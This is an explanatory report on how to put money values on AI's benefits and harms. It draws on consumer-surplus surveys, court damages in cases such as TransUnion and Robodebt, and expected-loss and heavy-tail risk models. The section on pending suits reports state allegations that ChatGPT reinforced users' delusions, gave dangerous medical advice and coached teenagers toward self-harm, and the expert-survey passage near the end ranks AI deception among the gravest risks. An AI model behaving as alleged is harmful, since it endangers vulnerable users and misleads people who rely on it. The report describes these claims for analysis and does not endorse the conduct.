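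*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports the averages, which include answers from students who did not use the apps. A minus sign means students would pay to be rid of the app.

| Value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User would leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| User would leave while others may leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone would leave: users' answers | −$24 | −$6 |
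| Everyone would leave: users' and non-users' answers | −$43 | −$9 |

The average student on TikTok would need to be paid $55 to quit while others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone to quit, themselves included. Compared with a world without TikTok, the student is therefore $24 worse off as a user and would be $79 worse off as a non-user surrounded by users. The student keeps using TikTok because being left out is worse. The standard survey measures only the $55 difference between using TikTok and being left out, so it records a benefit from a product that has made the student worse off. When the researchers asked why people stayed on an app they wished were gone, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

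The students may not represent users in general. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to join the deactivation study, and people who want a break from an app may be more willing to join. About 60% of TikTok users placed a negative value on having it on campus for four weeks, but when asked a simpler question, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some may have wanted only a month off. However, the method doesn't produce negative values for every product. Students still valued map apps highly when everyone would lose them, and only 5% wanted a world without them.

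### Does AI create the same trap?

The closest test so far concerns schoolwork. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked parents of teenagers what they would pay to give their child a three-month AI subscription worth $60. In one version of the experiment, parents offered $17.98 on average if 20% of other teenagers in their state used AI and $26.02 if 80% did. The subscription was the same in both cases, but a consumer surplus survey would record the extra $8 as a benefit.

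Some parents in the main experiment also read about a study in which students who had used AI freely scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when they later had to work without it. This warning had virtually no effect on what parents would pay, but it increased the share who would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, which was 57% among those who read it and 44% among the others. The researchers also found that news of higher use did not improve parents' opinion of the product or weaken their support for a ban, which suggests that parents were not simply taking AI's popularity as a sign of quality.

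This is good evidence that competition raises the measured value of AI, but weaker evidence that AI leaves families worse off. Parents gave a yes or no answer about a ban, with no money at stake, so nobody knows how much they would pay for one. A stronger warning did reduce what they would pay for the subscription. Support for a ban also depended on the product, with 56% in favour of banning AI that solves maths problems but only 39% in favour of banning a structured AI tutor.

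The trap is most plausible where people compete, such as for grades and jobs. Nearly half of the respondents in the $172 billion survey used AI for work, and some of them may value it partly because their colleagues have it. But 84% used it to look for information, which is more like using a map app. Average valuations also fell between March and July 2026 while the number of users grew, and strong peer pressure by itself would not produce that pattern.

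Opinion polls seem to offer more direct evidence. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports that 42% of British adults, and 55% of those aged 18 to 24, would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week. These figures don't show that people are trapped into using AI they would rather get rid of, because the 42% and the 50% could be entirely different people. Similarly, King's College London (2026) found that 48% of the British public would prefer to avoid AI and 43% expect to use it, but those groups need not overlap either.

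Even a modest trap could erase the imaginary chatbot's benefits. Suppose the $60 million figure came from a survey in which users asked for an average of $6 to give it up for a year. If being left out costs a person $4, each user's real gain is only $2, or $20 million in total. If 5 million non-users also lose $4 each, their $20 million loss cancels that gain, before counting the chatbot's other harms.

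### Benefits missing from the total

The $172 billion leaves out benefits as well. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices. A survey of consumers misses whatever part of that gain goes to employers. It may also miss gains to customers who don't know that AI helped them. In online retail experiments reported in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), AI raised sales without any sign of lower customer satisfaction, and shoppers returned 3.9% fewer orders where AI wrote the product descriptions.

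These omissions could be larger than the measured surplus. Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* quotes two forecasts of how much more the economy will produce from the same labour and capital. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add no more than 0.71% over ten years, while Tyler Cowen expects half a percentage point every year. In a US economy of roughly $30 trillion, even Acemoglu's upper limit would be worth about $210 billion a year after ten years. Faster scientific discovery could add more. Some of this would overlap with the survey's estimate, because people who use AI at work already include part of its value in their answers.

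Nobody can therefore say whether $172 billion is too high or too low as an estimate of AI's net benefit. But higher productivity eventually appears in profits, wages and prices, where statisticians can measure it in money, while lost privacy and trust mostly don't. When ONS (2026), the UK's statistics office, asked adults about AI's negative effects, 81% mentioned the difficulty of telling whether news is fake and 77% the use of personal data without consent. Those percentages show that the concerns are widespread, but an analyst can't subtract them from $172 billion. A cost-benefit analysis that counts only sums of money will tend to favour AI even if the missing benefits are as large as the missing harms.

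The $172 billion is also easy to misuse when valuing a single chatbot, because the survey asked people about losing every AI tool at once. Someone who loses one chatbot can switch to another, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The imaginary chatbot's benefit is therefore only what its users would lose by switching to the next best one. If its owner instead credited it with the survey's mean valuation, its 10 million users would appear to gain $14.9 billion a year, nearly 150 times the $102 million in harms.

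## What have courts and governments paid for such harms?

When someone wins a lawsuit over a ruined reputation, a judge or jury has to name a sum, and somebody has to pay it. Most entries in incident databases include no such figure, and people who name a figure in a survey don't have to pay it. But the sum a court awards depends on the harm and also on who may sue, what they can prove and how badly the defendant behaved.

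Courts award three main kinds of damages. Compensatory damages aim to make up for the harm the claimant suffered, which can include distress or damage to reputation. Statutory damages are set by a legislature in advance, usually as a range per person, so claimants don't have to prove the size of their loss. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others.

### A terrorism alert in a credit file

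The US Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) involved software from the credit-reporting company TransUnion that told businesses whether a customer's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only names. In an earlier case, TransUnion had confused Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, with a woman born in 1971. A jury awarded Cortez $50,000 for the harm and $750,000 in punitive damages, but the judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000.

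TransUnion changed little, and in February 2011 a car salesman refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a Nissan because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car, and he cancelled a trip to Mexico. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, under a law that allows statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 each for wilful violations. The jury awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced the punitive damages to $3,936.88 each, four times the statutory damages, which brought the total down to about $40 million.

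The Supreme Court then ruled, by five votes to four, that most of these people could not recover anything. To claim damages in a federal court, a person must have "standing", which requires not just a broken law but a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Intangible harm can qualify, chiefly when it resembles a harm that American courts have long recognised, such as damage to reputation or the disclosure of private information. TransUnion had sent businesses alerts about 1,853 of the class members during the seven months at issue, so those people had standing. The other 6,332 did not, because no business had received alerts about them in that period, as both sides agreed. The majority compared an unsent alert to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer.

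The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion had exposed them to a risk of future harm. The majority replied that a woman who drives home safely just ahead of a reckless driver has no claim against him, though she would if he had hit her. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, noted that TransUnion had disclosed the alerts of nearly a quarter of the class in only seven months, and asked what percentage would be high enough.

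Refusing to pay for risk leads to an undercount when people who lose don't find out, can't prove what happened or don't bother to claim. Otherwise, the total is about the same. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-5 chance of losing $1,000. A court could award all of them $200 for the risk, or wait and award $1,000 to each of the 2,000 or so who lose. Either way, the total is about $2 million.

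That may have happened here. In December 2022 the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $9 million settlement open to any of the 6,332 who could show that a business had received the alert. Only 305 applied, and the administrator accepted 147 claims, from about 2% of the group. Nobody knows how many of the rest suffered the same harm, since some may never have applied for credit while the alert was on file.

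The standing rule would exclude most of the privacy loss caused by the imaginary chatbot. If the company stores its users' conversations carelessly but nobody else sees them, a federal court is likely to value the loss at zero, even if it affects millions of people. The Supreme Court left open whether people who know about a risk could sue over the distress it causes them, but most chatbot users would not know about the risk. State courts follow their own rules on standing, so the price of the same harm can depend on where people sue.

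### Robodebt's forecast and its bill

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and used simple automation, not machine learning, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in half a year of work, then claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging turns this into A$500 in each of 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while out of work. The government issued a debt to anyone who failed to explain such a gap.

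In 2015 the government forecast that a package of measures, mostly Robodebt, would save A$1.7 billion over five years. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet mentioned no legal risk, according to findings of the later royal commission quoted by Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives a higher forecast of A$4.7 billion and reports actual savings of A$406 million. The scheme cost A$971 million to run and wind back, leaving a net loss of A$565 million, according to a passage of the commission's report read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

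The scheme therefore lost money before anyone paid compensation for distress. Most of the forecasting error was financial and came from savings that never appeared and debts that turned out to be unlawful. Because the forecast measured savings to the budget, it also left out the scheme's effects on the people who received the letters.

Payments to those people came in stages:

| Payment | A$ million | What it covers |
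|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 751 | Money the government had wrongly taken |
| First settlement (2020) | 112 | Mostly interest on that money, plus legal costs |
| Second settlement (2025) | Up to 475 | Distress, illness and other losses, plus a litigation funder's commission |
| Costs of the second settlement | Up to 73.5 | Lawyers and administration |

AAP puts the 2020 Robodebt settlement at A$1.2 billion and iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* puts it at A$1.8 billion, but these totals include refunds and cancelled debts. The new money was A$112 million. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), about 394,000 people were to share what remained after legal costs, which works out at roughly A$263 each. The judge approved the settlement partly because he thought the claims for distress were weak. The settlement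 also bound about 202,000 other people, who received nothing and lost the right to sue over the same matter.

The second settlement did pay for distress. The government agreed to it in September 2025, after the royal commission had published documents suggesting that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. These documents allowed victims to claim for misconduct in public office. The victims had suffered no more than in 2020, but compensation for their distress rose from almost nothing to several hundred million dollars because there was better evidence of the government's fault.

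Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving any loss, since they very likely suffered some stress. Those who had not repaid one, or who had owed at least as much as the government took, can get A$1,000 if they show some loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment and receive up to A$20,000 for distress that followed from a financial or physical loss and up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Aggravated damages, which compensate for especially high-handed treatment, have no cap. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individual ones are due to start in mid-2028.

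Much of the harm will go uncompensated. About 116,000 people registered, although the government had raised unlawful debts against 433,000. If all 394,000 people eligible for the A$1,750 had claimed it, the cost would have been about A$690 million, far more than the whole fund. Any money left over goes back to the government. People who sent in their payslips after receiving a Robodebt letter get nothing for their anxiety if officials then used those payslips to calculate their debts.

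The sums for deaths are especially low. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims* (2025) reports that the royal commission found Robodebt caused multiple suicides. A victim's estate can claim funeral costs on top of the other losses, and a close relative who developed a psychiatric illness can claim up to A$50,000. Beach wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate". Damages compensate survivors, so they need not match the value of a statistical life (VSL), which runs to millions. An analyst who used this settlement to price a death would therefore greatly undercount it.

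### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government has set aside far more money for a similar failure. Over many years its tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to pay back childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications to check. They also demanded a whole year's benefits back over small mistakes, so the model was only part of the problem.

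In March 2020 the cabinet set aside €500 million for the parents. That December it promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. At that minimum, the original sum would have covered fewer than 17,000 people. By 2025 the amount available for the whole recovery operation had reached €11.6 billion, according to official answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The current budget is €11.3 billion, more than 22 times the first figure. The small recent drop was unspent 2025 money that had been returned, and ministers may still put it back for later years.

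The early figure was too low mainly because it priced a much smaller programme than the one that followed. The government later widened the help, for example by adding payments for children, and the budget also has to cover a large bureaucracy. The recovery agency had the equivalent of 1,909 full-time staff in August 2025, according to questions from members of the lower house, the Tweede Kamer. The 22-fold growth therefore does not show that officials undervalued each parent's distress by the same factor.

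The flat payment also doesn't give a price for distress alone. *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), the government's progress report, lists recognition of the injustice, compensation for official errors and payment of damages as separate aims, but the €30,000 minimum is a single sum. A parent who lost €5,000 may receive much more than that, while one whose family lost its home may receive far too little and have to claim more. Many larger claims have taken years. The government aims to finish by the end of 2027, and in March 2026 the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), the junior finance minister, was still reporting to parliament on developments in the system for further damages.

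### Pending suits over chatbots

Several US states are now asking courts to make OpenAI pay for harms from its chatbot, ChatGPT. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company, each in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

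The eight suits are pending, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Because they are suing in state courts under consumer protection laws, they avoid the federal standing rule that defeated most of the claims against TransUnion. That makes it easier to act on a diffuse harm, but any penalty may be a poor measure of the harm's size.

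Such laws commonly set a maximum penalty per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. Suppose the maximum is $5,000 and a state has 200,000 users. The penalty could reach $1 billion if each user counts as a separate violation, but only $50,000 if each of ten misleading advertisements does. Penalties also usually go to the state, so injured users may receive nothing even when the penalty is large.

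The states have used this approach successfully against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Newsroom America reports that they won $942 million from the company, and Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Meta also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Those sums give OpenAI and its liability insurers some idea of what losing could cost. They are weaker evidence of the monetary value of the harm to children, because a settlement also reflects each side's chances in court and its wish to avoid a trial.

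### When damages are too high

Fixed sums per person can far exceed the harm. The Supreme Court said that if everyone in the TransUnion class had received the jury's award, many would "first learn that they were 'injured' when they received a check". The excess grows with the number of users. If the law that Ramirez used applied to the imaginary chatbot and all 10 million users could claim, they would be owed between $1 billion and $10 billion, compared with the account's estimate of $30 million for their lost privacy and autonomy.

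Companies rarely pay such sums because most class actions settle for less. The district court cited a 2007 survey of settlements under the same law in which the average payment was $34.59 per person, about a third of the statutory minimum. Recipients may have lost more or less than that, since neither the legislature nor the lawyers had measured their loss.

Punitive damages are a poor measure of harm because they depend on how blameworthy the defendant was. The appeals court cut the TransUnion award because it found the company's conduct "reprehensible" but not bad enough to justify punitive damages more than six times the statutory damages, the law firm Orrick (2021) reports. An analyst pricing the harm to the class should leave out the punitive damages.

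Awarding a claimant more than they lost can bring the company's total payment closer to the total harm it caused. If only one victim in five sues, the company pays for the full harm only when each successful claimant receives five times their loss. But courts seldom know how many victims did not sue. If three in five sued and the court still awarded each of them five times their loss, the company would pay three times the harm.

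Legal costs distort settlement totals in both directions. A company may pay to end a weak claim because a trial would cost more than settling. In the TransUnion case, the claimants had reason to fear continuing. They faced another trial and a probable appeal, and the company had already submitted a bill for more than $1 million in costs that they might have had to pay. They accepted $9 million. *TransUnion's $9M FCRA Deal Yields $4.2M Atty Fees* (Clough, 2022) reports that $4.2 million of this went to their lawyers, an amount the judge approved despite calling it a "red flag". In Australia, the lawyers, the litigation funder and the administrator may together receive A$108.5 million of the second Robodebt settlement's A$548.5 million, or about a fifth.

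These errors can partly cancel out. The jury's statutory damages alone, at $984.22 for each of the 8,185 people, would have cost TransUnion about $8.1 million, and it eventually paid $9 million. By that rough measure, the company paid close to the value of the harm it had caused. But almost half of the money went to lawyers, 1,939 people shared most of the rest, and more than 6,000 others with a terrorism alert in their files received nothing.

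## Can expected-loss models capture rare failures?

Courts price a harm after someone has suffered it, but a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot needs an estimate beforehand, and it has to cover failures that nobody has seen yet. Banks, engineers and insurers use expected-loss models to make such estimates. The models work well for common losses because analysts can check them against many past cases, but analysts have few or no past cases of rare failures.

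### From scenarios to a total

An analyst starts by listing scenarios, meaning ways in which things could go wrong. For each one the analyst estimates how often it will happen in a year and what it will cost. The mean annual loss is then

E(L) = Σ fᵢ × sᵢ

where fᵢ is the expected number of events of type i in a year and sᵢ is their average cost.

The mean gives little indication of how large losses could be in a bad year, so the analyst also runs a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random number of events for each scenario and a random cost for each event, adds up the year's losses, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst then sorts the simulated years by total loss to find the percentiles. Only one simulated year in 100 has losses above the 99th percentile.

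Two lines of the imaginary chatbot's account show how the mean loss can be far above even the 99th percentile. Suppose the $2 million in recorded money losses comes from an average of 200 claims a year at $10,000 each. The other line, the very large failure, has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of costing $50 billion. Together they have a mean of $52 million a year. But the typical simulated year costs about $2 million, and if claims arrive independently, the 99th percentile is only about $2.3 million. A manager who looks only at that percentile will miss the large failure, even though the analyst put it in the model. A short simulation can miss it too, since 1,000 simulated years have a 37% chance of containing no large failure.

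### What incident records contain

A record of past incidents is the obvious source for the frequencies and costs. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collected more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses in its first five years. The database depends on journalists, so it overrepresents attention-grabbing incidents. Some entries describe a single event and others a news story that combines several, so the number of entries is a poor guide to frequency. Like MIT's tracker, the database also misses harms that build up without a distinct incident, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships.

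Relying on news reports can bias a model in either direction. Adding up the costs of reported incidents gives too low a total because it leaves out unreported ones. But reported incidents are probably worse than average, so applying their average cost to every customer complaint would give too high a total.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor also draws on news coverage. In *Mapping the unknown*, Alfi and Cone (2026) value both collections for their breadth but object that such repositories rely on crowdsourcing and lack consistent standards. They also find that US companies describe AI risks to investors in generic language that reveals little about how often incidents happen or how serious they are. Their employer, the consultancy Oxford Economics, has worked with the technology company HCLTech on a framework for recording AI incidents at US financial firms. It has fields for an incident's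 type, cause, and direct and indirect costs, as well as the kind of AI and the part of the business that used it. Cost data of this kind would fill a large gap, but the framework is still a template, and its makers have not tested it with people in the industry.

Companies would also have to fill it in. Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that the voluntary databases lack industry support and often omit the details that would help others avoid similar incidents. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI.

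Wei and Heim's definition of an incident includes near misses, which are especially useful for estimating the risk of rare disasters because they happen more often. Suppose the chatbot has one near miss every ten years, and engineers judge that one in 100 of them would turn into the very large failure. They can then estimate the failure's annual probability as 1/10 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000, before it has ever happened. The estimate still depends on the engineers' judgement and on staff being willing to report near misses. American aviation encourages reporting by having the space agency NASA collect the reports, since NASA has no power to punish airlines.

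Even where victims can report a loss to the authorities, many don't. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI's cybercrime centre in 2024 with an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide. This 30-fold gap exaggerates the under-reporting, because the FBI's figure comes mainly from Americans and the global one includes spending on defence. The global estimate is also very uncertain, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

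### Operational losses at American banks

Large US banks have to keep much better records. They report their operational losses to the Federal Reserve, including losses from fraud, system failures and legal penalties. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) uses 259,408 of these losses, each of at least $20,000, from 36 banking groups between 2010 and 2018. Two earlier studies relied on public information, which misses many substantial losses, and had only about 7,300 and 2,426 losses.

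McLemore and Mihov measured each group's investment in AI by the share of its employees whose online résumés showed AI skills. Quarterly losses were 24% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher, or about $12 million more for the median group, which had $174 billion in assets. Large losses were also 22–30% more frequent, depending on the threshold for a large loss. The increase came from fraud by outsiders, system failures, and a category that covers unfair treatment of clients and breaches of regulations.

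Banks with heavy losses might hire AI specialists to reduce them, which would produce the same correlation. To rule this out, McLemore and Mihov used the fact that some banks had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research. Those banks could hire AI staff more easily when demand surged, for reasons that had little to do with their losses. The correlation remained. Losses rose about a year after a bank increased its AI staff, but the rise was temporary. The increase associated with AI staff was also smaller at banks with strong risk management. Both findings suggest that much of the increase came from early problems with adopting AI.

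This is good evidence that adopting AI can raise a company's losses, but it has limited use for pricing a chatbot's harms. The study compares banks and does not identify which losses AI caused. Its data end in 2018, years before banks had modern chatbots. It also counts only what the banks lost, so a customer's distress appears only if the bank paid for it. The largest 1% of losses averaged 0.012% of a group's assets, or about $21 million for the median group, so they cannot show how AI affects the chance of a loss that would destroy a bank.

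### Expert estimates in place of data

No comparable record exists for the harm that the most advanced AI systems might do, so modellers ask experts for estimates. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has developed one of the most detailed methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cybercrime.

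Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The team modelled nine of the 560 combinations its categories allow. For each of the nine, it estimated four quantities in a world without AI: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying the four gives the expected annual loss.

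The team then asked experts how these quantities would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts discussed their answers as a group and then answered again. A simulation combined the final estimates.

This takes a lot of expert time. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached, nine took part, and they covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model play five invented experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human experts, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These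 differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected loss. In the other two it appeared to reduce the loss, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those estimated for a world without AI. These ranges left out some of the extreme outcomes, which lowered the mean. The human experts' estimates, by contrast, were so skewed that the mean lay above the range containing the middle half of the simulated results.

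Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and known errors could make the estimates too high or too low. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders do not improve their defences in response, so they may overstate the harm. They may also understate it, because they mostly chose types of attack that were already common and asked experts about average damage rather than the full spread of possible damage. They say that asking only about averages probably leads to an underestimate when rare attacks are extremely costly, and they recommend modelling those attacks separately.

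Expected-loss models probably also undercount harm by treating the number of attackers as unrelated to their success rate, when easy targets should attract more criminals. Suppose that half of all years have 100 attacks with a 1% success rate, and the other half have 300 attacks with a 3% success rate. Multiplying the averages gives 200 × 2% = 4 successful attacks a year, but the true average is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on other events, can represent such links. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks for deciding how much AI risk is too much. SaferAI already uses a simple version, but it leaves out this link.

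Anterola and colleagues built a similar model in July 2026 to compare AI companies' safety thresholds. They describe its cybercrime inputs as their own illustrative assumptions. When they tried the same approach on biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number.

### The arithmetic of heavy tails

Rare losses would be hard to estimate even from a complete and accurate record. Statisticians often describe losses dominated by a few huge events with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

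P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x ≥ 1

The smallest possible loss is 1, which could stand for $1 million. A smaller exponent α gives a heavier tail, so very large losses are more likely. The median is 2^(1/α), and when α is greater than 1 the mean is α/(α − 1). With α = 1.1, the median is about 1.9 and the mean is 11, so a typical loss is less than a fifth of the average one.

The largest fraction q of losses contributes a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the expected loss. With α ≈ 1.1, the largest 1% of losses contributes 0.01^0.091, or about 66%. With a much lighter tail, such as α = 3, it would contribute only about 5%.

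Suppose a company has recorded 50 losses from the heavy-tailed distribution. The chance that none of them is in the largest 1% is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

| Record of 50 losses | Share of records | Mean recorded loss |
|---|---|---|
| Contains none of the largest 1% | 60% | 3.8 |
| Contains at least one | 40% | 22 |
| All records | 100% | 11 |

The sample mean is unbiased, because its average over all possible records is exactly the true mean, 11. But a company has only one record, and the mean of that record is probably too low. About ten in eleven records have a mean below 11, and half have a mean below about 4.5. The few remaining records have means far enough above 11 to bring the average up to 11.

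More data reduces the error very slowly. For long records, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/11), where n is the number of losses, so halving it takes 2^11, or 2,048, times as much data. A company with 50 recorded losses would need about 100,000 to halve its error.

The errors in decisions that companies base on their own records do not cancel out, although this is not systematic undercounting in the strict sense. If 1,000 companies each relied on their own record, about 900 would spend too little on safety, and most of the rest would spend too much because they had just had a disaster.

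An analyst can try to do better by fitting a Pareto curve to the record and using the curve's mean, which allows for losses larger than any seen so far. But the mean is extremely sensitive to the curve's exponent, α. If the true α is 1.1, an estimate from 50 losses has a standard error of about 1.1/√50, or 0.16. An estimate one standard error too high gives a mean of 4.9, while one equally far below the true value puts α below 1, where the mean is infinite. Economists call a related result the dismal theorem.

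The curve can also overstate the loss even when the exponent is right, because it has no upper limit. If the smallest loss is $1 million and α is 1.1, about 16% of the mean comes from losses above $100 trillion, which is roughly the world's annual output and more than any chatbot company's customers could lose. An analyst therefore has to choose a cap, and the choice can matter as much as the data. A cap of $1 billion on each loss would reduce the mean from $11 million to $6 million.

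### Ten years without a catastrophe

The imaginary chatbot's very large failure is an extreme case of the same problem. The failure's true expected cost is $50 million a year, but no ten-year record can produce an estimate close to that. The estimate is zero in the 99% of records with no such failure. In a record with one failure, it is $50 billion ÷ 10, or $5 billion a year, which is 100 times the true figure.

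A clean record rules out very high probabilities. If the failure had an annual probability above 26%, at least 95% of ten-year records would contain one. But a clean record is almost as likely if the probability is 1 in 100 as if it is 1 in a million, and the expected loss is $500 million in the first case and $50,000 in the second.

Pooling the records of similar products would help a little. Observing a hundred chatbots for ten years provides 1,000 years of experience, but a failure that happens on average once in 1,000 years would still be missing from those records 37% of the time. The records would provide even less information if all the chatbots ran on the same underlying AI model, because a single flaw could make them all fail together.

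### When the model itself is wrong

Engineers can estimate the probability of something that has never happened by reasoning about how it could happen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the resulting number is correct only if the reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

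In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these chances adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, so the overall probability is about a thousand times the report's figure.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic for most research. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. A flaw can be in the theory, the model of the particular situation or the calculations. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield 4–8 megatons. Their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese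 fisherman.

A flaw in a risk analysis doesn't always mean the danger is greater than estimated. A safety analysis for a particle collider in New York State put the chance that it would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year of operation. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that such analyses had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have survived to observe the alternative. When they corrected for this, they found the risk was below one in a trillion.

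The chance that a safety assessment is flawed is therefore a poor substitute for the chance of a catastrophe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider and concludes that the upper bound on its risk consists mostly of the chance of such a flaw. That is correct for an upper bound, but in the one-in-a-billion example the upper bound is about 1 in 1,000, while the best estimate is 1 in a million. An analyst who used the upper bound in a cost-benefit analysis would overstate the expected loss a thousandfold.

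Model error matters more when the original estimate is small. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the chatbot's safety analysis is flawed and, if it is, a 1% chance of the $50 billion failure. If the analysis put the probability of failure at 1 in a million, the expected loss rises from $50,000 to about $5 million. If it put the probability at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss rises only from $50 million to about $55 million. Where an analysis gives a very high probability, the same doubts should lower it.

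Ord and colleagues consider the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also recommend finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent analyses each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000. Two models that rely on the same experts or the same AI tests offer much less protection.

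### Putting the tail back

When the record contains no disasters, analysts usually add one to the model by describing a catastrophic scenario and asking experts how likely it is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such estimates for AI by comparing them with the risk assessment for the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Those engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that when a decision is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers must work with imprecise and contested probabilities.

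These estimates can easily be too high. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further precautions. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons development, ranked highest at 21.5%.

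If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Perhaps few of the experts meant to predict that. But the risks overlap, and one AI-assisted biological attack could count under several headings. With enough overlap, the overall chance could be little more than 21.5%, and adding up the 18 expected losses would double-count much of the harm.

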